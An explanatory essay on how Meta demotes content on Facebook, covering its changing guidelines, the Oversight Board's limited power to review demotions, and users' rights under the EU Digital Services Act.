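In October 2021 Facebook's engineers noticed a surge of misinformation in the feed. The Verge's *A Facebook bug led to increased views of harmful content* (2022), which drew on an internal report, found that the ranking system had been distributing posts from repeat misinformation offenders instead of suppressing them. Views of those accounts' posts rose by as much as 30% worldwide. The surge died down after a few weeks, then returned several times before engineers fixed the fault on 11 March 2022. Facebook's systems had also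 failed to properly demote Russian state media and posts that probably contained nudity or violence. The fault dated from 2019 but had no noticeable effect until October 2021.

The internal report called this a "massive ranking failure" that had exposed up to half of all feed views to potential risks. Osborne, by then a Meta spokesperson, said that posts had been demoted inconsistently on five occasions, with "small, temporary increases to internal metrics", and that the bug had not affected content that met the threshold for deletion. He also said that very few posts were eligible for demotion, but Carpenter (2022), in *Another Facebook mishap proves it's too big to manage*, complained that he gave no data for this. The report and Osborne's account are compatible if the bug affected ranking in up to half of all views but changed the outcome for few of them.

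If the bug switched the demotions off completely, the 30% increase implies that they had been reducing those accounts' views by at most about 23%, since 100 is 23% less than 130. That is far less than a 90% cut in views. But the bug may have disabled only some of the demotions, or disabled them only some of the time. Cutting a post's ranking score also may not reduce its views by the same proportion, especially if its author's followers have few other posts to see.

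### The published rules on borderline content

Zuckerberg wrote that suggestive photos had drawn more engagement "before we changed the distribution curve", so Facebook was already demoting some of them by November 2018. It had made less progress with speech. In April 2019 Facebook described existing penalties for clickbait and copied content, with stricter ones for publishers who kept offending, but it said only that it was "working to understand" borderline content.

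In September 2021 Facebook first collected its demotions in one public list, which Stepanov (2021) introduced in *Sharing Our Content Distribution Guidelines*. The list described the kinds of posts Facebook demoted but not how much it demoted them. Officials told The Verge that more detail might help people evade the system.

Meta's *Content Distribution Guidelines* (2025) include a log of later changes. In December 2021 the company added hostile speech to its borderline demotions, three years after Zuckerberg had used offensive posts as an example of borderline content. It also dropped conspiracy networks that could incite violence from the borderline list because it had begun removing them. In June 2023 it stopped demoting borderline vaccine content. In October 2023 it deleted the borderline guideline, explaining that "we take a personalized ranking approach to this type of content".

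Meta now makes borderline content less visible "for those who prefer not to see it", while its remaining guidelines cover content that it demotes for everyone. In *The performance of borderline content on Facebook*, Rogers and Koronska (2026) take this to mean that Meta demotes borderline content only for users who ask to see less of it. They may be right, but Meta could also infer the preference from behavior such as hiding similar posts. Meta has not explained how it treats users who have expressed no preference, and there are probably many of them.

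Like the opt-out Zuckerberg had promised, personalisation restores some of the audience for borderline posts, so people have less reason to make milder ones. Suppose 1,000 people would see a borderline post, 400 of them dislike such posts, and demotion cuts views by 90%. Demoting the post for everyone leaves 100 views. Demoting it only for the 400 leaves 640, including all the people most likely to enjoy and share it. If the only aim is to spare people posts they dislike, personalisation does that without reducing what the other 600 see.

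Rogers and Koronska did not find a resurgence of borderline content in the first US presidential election after the change. From January to early November 2024, links to borderline sources received about 331,000 of the 47 million engagements with election-related links in their sample, or 0.7%. They counted a source as borderline if it was politically extreme or promoted conspiracy theories or pseudoscience, whereas Facebook used the term for content that came close to breaking its rules. Meta had also been reducing the reach of all political content, so the low figure is weak evidence about personalised ranking.

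### Likely violating content and the January 2025 announcement

Meta had a separate guideline for content that likely violated its rules, and it kept that guideline when it deleted the one for borderline content. In January 2025, however, the company announced that it would end most demotions of likely violating content. It also announced that it would loosen its rules on some kinds of speech and end the fact-checking programme, which had led to demotions. It would narrow automated detection to focus on illegal and severe violations, and would act on lesser ones only after a user reported a post.

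Zuckerberg's reason was that the systems made too many mistakes. In the earlier example, demoting every post that scored 0.6 would penalise four innocent posts for every six that broke a rule. Ending the demotion spares the four, but also lets the six circulate normally until someone reports them. A Meta spokesman told Platformer (*Meta surrenders to the right on speech*, 2025) that complaints about excessive enforcement came from across the political divide, including people whose pro-Palestinian posts Facebook had removed.

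Ten current and former employees told Platformer the January changes as a whole were likely to increase harmful speech substantially. One, who had worked on safety for years, said the classifiers Meta was switching off had meaningfully reduced the spread of hate movements. EFF, a digital rights group, thought it would be good in theory to rely less on automated flagging and add staff for appeals, but it condemned the looser rules on anti-LGBTQ+ speech. FIRE, a free-speech group, was eager to see the results and argued for narrow, well-defined rules that leave less room for subjective judgement.

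The published guideline changed less than the announcement suggested. In March 2026 it still listed hate speech, bullying and harassment, graphic violence and adult nudity among the likely violating content that Meta demotes. However, the announcement referred only to "most" demotions, and the list does not show how often Meta uses each one. The log can also lag behind practice. For example, in October 2024 Meta recorded that it had not used its demotion of fake accounts since 2022.

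Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta’s lax community standards have led to increased harassment*, reported a finding by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that hateful comments on Facebook had quadrupled since 2025. The employees had predicted a rise. But Meta had changed its rules, detection and demotions together, so the figure can't show how much ending the demotions contributed.

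### What Meta still demotes

In July 2025 Meta removed fourteen more guidelines, including those on ad farms, unoriginal news articles, sensationalist health content, posts by repeat violators, suspicious virality and unsafe reporting about suicide. It gave a reason for removing only one, the guideline on comments that people were likely to report or hide, which it had moved to personalised ranking. The ad farm penalty was one of the two that mattered most in Facebook's long experiment, so if Meta dropped the penalty along with the guideline, it may have given up some long-term activity.

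Removing a guideline does not always mean that a type of post gets full distribution. Neowin's *Meta explains what it does to creators who post unoriginal content* quotes Meta's warning that videos that merely stitch together or narrate other people's clips will probably lose reach. On 2 December 2026 Meta also added a new reason for reducing reach. Realistic AI-generated images, video and audio without a label may no longer be eligible for recommendation, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Cuts Recommendation Reach for Unlabeled Realistic AI Content* (2026).

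For borderline content, including borderline hate speech, Meta's latest published rule is still personalised ranking. *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that users can now also add or remove interests by typing a request to a chatbot. A user who wants fewer posts that nearly count as hate speech would have to think of asking for that, which is a less obvious request than removing an interest in football.

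Outsiders cannot easily check how much demotion reduces views of borderline content. Rogers (2025), in *The need for greater transparency in the moderation*, criticises platforms for releasing much less information about the posts they demote than about those they remove. She wants them to define borderline content more clearly, publish data on demotions and notify affected users.

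## The independent oversight body and who can review a demotion

Zuckerberg's other large commitment in the note was to create an independent appeals body whose rulings on some of Facebook's decisions would be binding. According to the text in the Dutch Ministry of Health file, Facebook would pilot the body in several regions in the first half of 2019 and establish it by the end of that year.

Zuckerberg gave three reasons for making the oversight body independent. Independence would keep Facebook's teams from having too much power, hold those teams accountable, and assure users that decisions were not made for commercial reasons. The note left open how to choose the body's members, how to keep them independent of Facebook but committed to the principles they must uphold, how people would petition them, and how they would choose cases from potentially millions of requests.

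Zuckerberg partly answered the last of these on the press call, according to Facebook's transcript. Facebook would handle the first appeal, and a user who was still unhappy could go to the outside body, which might choose the most important cases as "some of the higher courts" do. Another reporter asked whether he would consider stepping down as chairman of Facebook's board. He said that was not the right way to go, and pointed to the appeals body as a way to bring more independence into the company's systems. But the reporter had asked about how executives run the company, and an appeals body that rules on posts has no say over that.

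### From promise to Oversight Board

In January 2019 Facebook published a *Draft Charter* (2019) for consultation, in which it asked how it could ensure the body's independent judgment. It then held workshops in six cities, including Singapore and New York, where participants debated sample cases. These workshops were the closest Facebook came to the pilots it had promised. Facebook (2019) released the final charter on 17 September. It said that because so many people had told it to make the body independent, it would set up an independent trust, a legal arrangement in which trustees hold money for a stated purpose.

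By the end of 2019 the body, now called the Oversight Board, had a charter and a trust but no members. Facebook announced the first 20 in May 2020. The Board began accepting appeals of removals in October 2020 and issued its first decisions in January 2021, about a year after the note's deadline. The delay seems forgivable, since no social media company had tried to build such an institution before. In April 2021, Rosen (2021) announced in *Users Can Now Appeal Content Left Up on Facebook or Instagram* that people could also appeal Facebook's decision to leave up someone else's post.

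### How independent the Board is

The Board would be fully independent of Meta only if the company could not choose the Board's members, cut off its funding, control its cases or punish it for a ruling. The Board meets some of these conditions much better than others.

Meta chose the first co-chairs and then chose the other original members with them. Since then, under the Oversight Board's charter (2023), a committee of the Board has selected candidates and the trustees have appointed them. Meta appoints the trustees. They include Kate O'Regan, a former judge of South Africa's Constitutional Court, and Robert Post, a former dean of Yale Law School, according to the Oversight Board's *How We Are Governed*. The trustees can remove a member for breaking the code of conduct but not for a decision about content. Facebook (2019) recorded that participants in the consultation had asked for clearer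 terms on removing members.

Meta provides all of the Oversight Board's money through a trust. It pays in advance and cannot take the money back to punish the Board for a ruling. However, under the Oversight Board's bylaws (2025), Meta uses the trust's reports on how well the Board is working to decide how much to give in future. Members who want the Board to survive therefore have some reason to avoid antagonising the company, even though nobody can dismiss them for it.

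The Board has sole discretion over which eligible cases it takes, but Meta largely decides what is eligible. Meta can amend the part of the bylaws that lists what users may appeal without a Board vote. It only has to consult the Board and get the trustees' consent, which they may not unreasonably withhold.

Meta also controls much of the information the Board sees. The draft charter had suggested that the Board would see all the relevant material Facebook had when it made its decision. But under the bylaws, Meta may decline a request for extra information if it determines that the Board doesn't reasonably need it. In the Board's best-known case, its 2021 review of Donald Trump's suspension from Facebook, the Board asked the company 46 questions. Facebook refused to answer seven, including one about how its feed had affected the visibility of Trump's posts.

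Meta has little influence over particular rulings, but a good deal of influence over what the Board can rule on, what it can find out and whether it continues to exist.

AlgorithmWatch had anticipated that a board funded by Facebook might not be independent of it. The irrevocable trust addresses this problem fairly well as long as the money lasts. But AlgorithmWatch's main objection was that it could not see how any board could decide about speech for the whole world when countries disagree so much. Denying the Holocaust is a crime in Germany and Israel but not in the United States, and attitudes to nudity differ just as widely. For this reason, AlgorithmWatch declined when Facebook's German policy staff asked it to suggest people for a selection committee.

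The charter avoids part of this difficulty by having the Board apply Meta's rules and values rather than national law. Meta can still block a post where a country's law requires it. The Board also uses international human rights law as a common standard, which gives members from different countries a shared way to argue about a case. In *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, its report on its first five years, the Board concedes that applying obligations written for governments to a company takes "interpretation and imagination". The shared standard doesn't remove the disagreement that worried AlgorithmWatch, because people still differ in how they weigh freedom of expression against its permitted limits.

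### What binds Meta

In a letter quoted in FIPP's *6 questions about Facebook’s planned oversight body*, Zuckerberg promised that the body's decisions would bind the company "even if I or anyone at Facebook disagrees". Meta has seven days to carry out a decision to restore or remove a post, unless doing so could break the law. It must also look for identical posts in a similar context, but it has to act on them only if it determines that doing so is technically and operationally feasible.

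Meta must respond publicly to the Board's wider recommendations within 60 days, but it can reject them. The same is true of policy advisory opinions, which Meta can request on a general question rather than a single post.

The Board's binding power therefore covers very little content. In February 2024 alone, Meta received more than 7 million appeals from people whose posts it had removed under its hateful conduct rules. The Board assigns five members to a standard case and aims to decide it within 90 days. Almost all of the Board's influence on ordinary users has to come through its recommendations.

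The Oversight Board does seem to influence Meta. It reports that Meta has implemented 75% of its more than 300 recommendations. One set concerned the Arabic word "shaheed", often translated as "martyr". Meta had treated the word as praise when people used it about someone on its list of dangerous individuals, and this led to more removals than any other word. After Meta adopted most of the Board's advice, the daily number of posts that contained the word and drew over 50,000 views rose by 19.5%. The Board's figure is a before-and-after comparison, so news events may explain some of the rise. The 75% implementation rate is also a weak measure of the Board's power, because it counts a clearer notice to users the same as a change to a major rule, and the Board may avoid recommending things it expects Meta to refuse.

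### Whether a user can appeal a demotion

Suppose a photographer posts a suggestive but permitted picture, and Facebook demotes it so that it gets a tenth of the views it otherwise would. To appeal to the Oversight Board, she needs a reference number, which Meta issues after she has exhausted its own appeals process. She probably doesn't know that Facebook demoted the picture, so she wouldn't know to appeal. Even if she guesses, Meta's *How to appeal to the Oversight Board* (2024) lists only content that Meta has taken down or left up as eligible for appeal. The bylaws of June 2025 don't mention demotion among the decisions users can appeal.

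Someone who thinks the picture should not be on Facebook at all has a better chance of a review, because they can report it, appeal Meta's decision to leave it up, and then ask the Board to take the case. But the Board would then choose between removing the picture and allowing it, with or without a warning screen, even though demotion was supposed to be the alternative to those two options.

The charter is slightly broader than the bylaws. It lets the Board reverse "a designation that led to an enforcement outcome", such as a label of graphic violence that puts a warning screen over a post. Classifying a post as borderline is arguably also such a designation. Even so, the photographer could not bring a case, because the bylaws control which cases users can bring. Meta can ask the Board about the treatment of content beyond whether to allow or remove it, so it can raise a question about a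 demotion even though the affected user cannot.

The bylaws come closest to covering demotion in a list of appeals that people will be able to make "in the future". One would let people argue that a post fact-checkers rated false should not have been eligible for fact-checking. Facebook demoted posts with that rating, so a successful appeal could have undone a demotion. Nearly five years after the Board began taking cases, the bylaws still listed this as a future appeal, and by then Meta had ended fact-checking in the United States.

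Alan Rusbridger, a former editor of The Guardian and one of the Oversight Board's first members, told a committee of Britain's House of Lords in March 2021 that the Board's members were already a bit frustrated at being able only to take posts down or leave them up. He asked what they could do if they wanted to make something less viral.

The Oversight Board has commented on demotion in a few cases. In December 2023 it reviewed two videos from the Israel–Hamas war, one of a hostage being kidnapped and one of the aftermath of a strike near a hospital in Gaza. Meta had removed both, then restored them behind warning screens and stopped recommending them to users. The Board agreed with the warning screens but disapproved of the reduced reach, because it thought the public interest in such videos was too high. It reviewed these demotions only because Meta had first removed the posts. Meta has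 also asked the Board about demotion directly. In 2022 it requested an opinion on whether to keep removing false claims about COVID-19 or to use milder measures such as labels and reduced distribution. The Board advised Meta to keep removing the most dangerous claims while the global health emergency lasted.

The Board has also pressed Meta to publish how certain a classifier must be before it removes a post or sends it to a reviewer, and Meta has only partly complied. Publishing an equivalent threshold for demotion would help users better understand why their posts lose reach, but the Oversight Board's five-year report doesn't list a request for one. The report also doesn't list a right to appeal demotions among the changes the Board has won.

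This gap undermines Zuckerberg's third reason for independence. Facebook has a commercial interest in removals, but a much more direct one in ranking. In 2020, Zuckerberg said he would not launch a ranking change that materially reduced meaningful social interactions. An independent reviewer would be most useful for ranking decisions, both to users who think Facebook has demoted their posts and to those who think it promotes harmful ones, but the Board can't hear either complaint as an appeal.

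### The right to contest a demotion in the European Union

The European Union's Digital Services Act, which has applied to the largest platforms since August 2023, treats demotion as a restriction on a user's content. Under Article 17, a platform that removes or demotes a post because it is illegal or incompatible with the platform's terms must tell the author why, whether it used automated tools, and how to object. Article 20 gives the author at least six months to complain to the platform. Under Article 21, the author can also go to court or to a certified dispute settlement body outside the company. That body's decisions do not bind the platform.

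In July 2024 a court in Amsterdam held that X, formerly Twitter, had broken the Act by limiting the visibility of a user, Danny Mekić, without properly explaining why.

It is less clear that they protect borderline content. Article 17 applies when a platform acts against a post because it is illegal or incompatible with the platform's terms, and Meta describes borderline posts as neither. Meta could argue that it owes the photographer no explanation. She could reply that the Act defines terms and conditions broadly enough to include Meta's published guidelines on what it demotes, so a picture that falls under those guidelines is incompatible with the terms. Her argument is harder to make now that Meta has deleted the borderline guideline and ranks such posts separately for each user. The Act fits likely violating content better, because Meta demotes those posts on the prediction that they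 break its terms.

| Meta's decision | User appeal to the Oversight Board | User's rights under the Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|
| Removes a post | Yes, with a binding ruling | Reasons, complaint and outside dispute body |
| Leaves up a post that someone reported | Yes, with a binding ruling | Complaint and outside dispute body |
| Demotes a post as likely violating | No | Probably the same as for removal |
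| Demotes a borderline post | No | Uncertain |

European regulators can also fine platforms, which the Board cannot. *Meta avoids EU fine with two-click content reporting* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Meta settled a case under the Act and avoided a fine by agreeing to let people in the EU report illegal content in two clicks. That case was about reporting posts rather than demoting them, but it shows that regulators can put pressure on Meta in a way that a body relying on its voluntary commitments can't.

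### The Board since January 2025

In January 2025, Meta announced that it would loosen its speech rules, end fact-checking in the United States and stop most demotions of content that likely violates its rules. It could have asked the Board for an advisory opinion first, but it did not, and the bylaws did not require it to. The Board at first welcomed the news that Meta would revise its approach to fact-checking. In April, in a group of decisions on individual posts, it was much more critical, saying that Meta had made the changes hastily and had not shown what it had done to assess their effect on human rights. It asked the company to examine the harm the changes might do to vulnerable groups.

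Meta later asked the Board for advice on expanding Community Notes, which let users add context to posts, to other countries, and the Board agreed, according to Turner's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (2026). FinanzNachrichten.de's *Meta: Aufsichtsgremium warnt vor der Abschaffung unabhängiger Faktenchecks* (2026) reports that in September 2026, when Meta planned to test the notes in 16 Latin American countries, the Board saw benefits for free expression but warned against abolishing independent fact-checks. Meta has said that a note, unlike a fact-checker's rating, does not reduce a post's distribution. Wherever notes replace fact-checkers, there will be fewer demotions to appeal and less to slow the spread of false stories.

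Opinions of the Board differ widely. Turner, writing for Meta, calls it an "industry-leading model", while Platformer's *Oversight Board* judged after five years that few people were satisfied with the result. The Board itself admitted to "frustrations and moments when hoped-for impact did not materialize", and no other platform has joined it or set up anything similar. It still criticises Meta, and in October 2026 it faulted the company's handling of political accounts in the United States and Brazil and called for more transparent and consistent enforcement around elections (IANS, *Oversight Board criticises Meta over election-related moderation errors*, 2026). *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026), which the Board published the same month, argues for independent oversight of companies that build AI.

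The Oversight Board's remit is still growing. In 2026 it began a pilot in which it reviews Meta's decisions to disable accounts, and by June it had raised concerns about due process, according to MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process* (2026). On 2 December it took up the case of an Instagram account whose name contained a racial slur and whose profile picture showed Romanian fascists and dictators of the last century, as it announced in *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026). People notice and complain when their accounts disappear, which may be why the Board's remit grew to cover accounts before demotions. In its five-year report, the Board said that the trust had fully funded its operations up to 2027. How long it operates after that depends on how much more Meta decides to pay.
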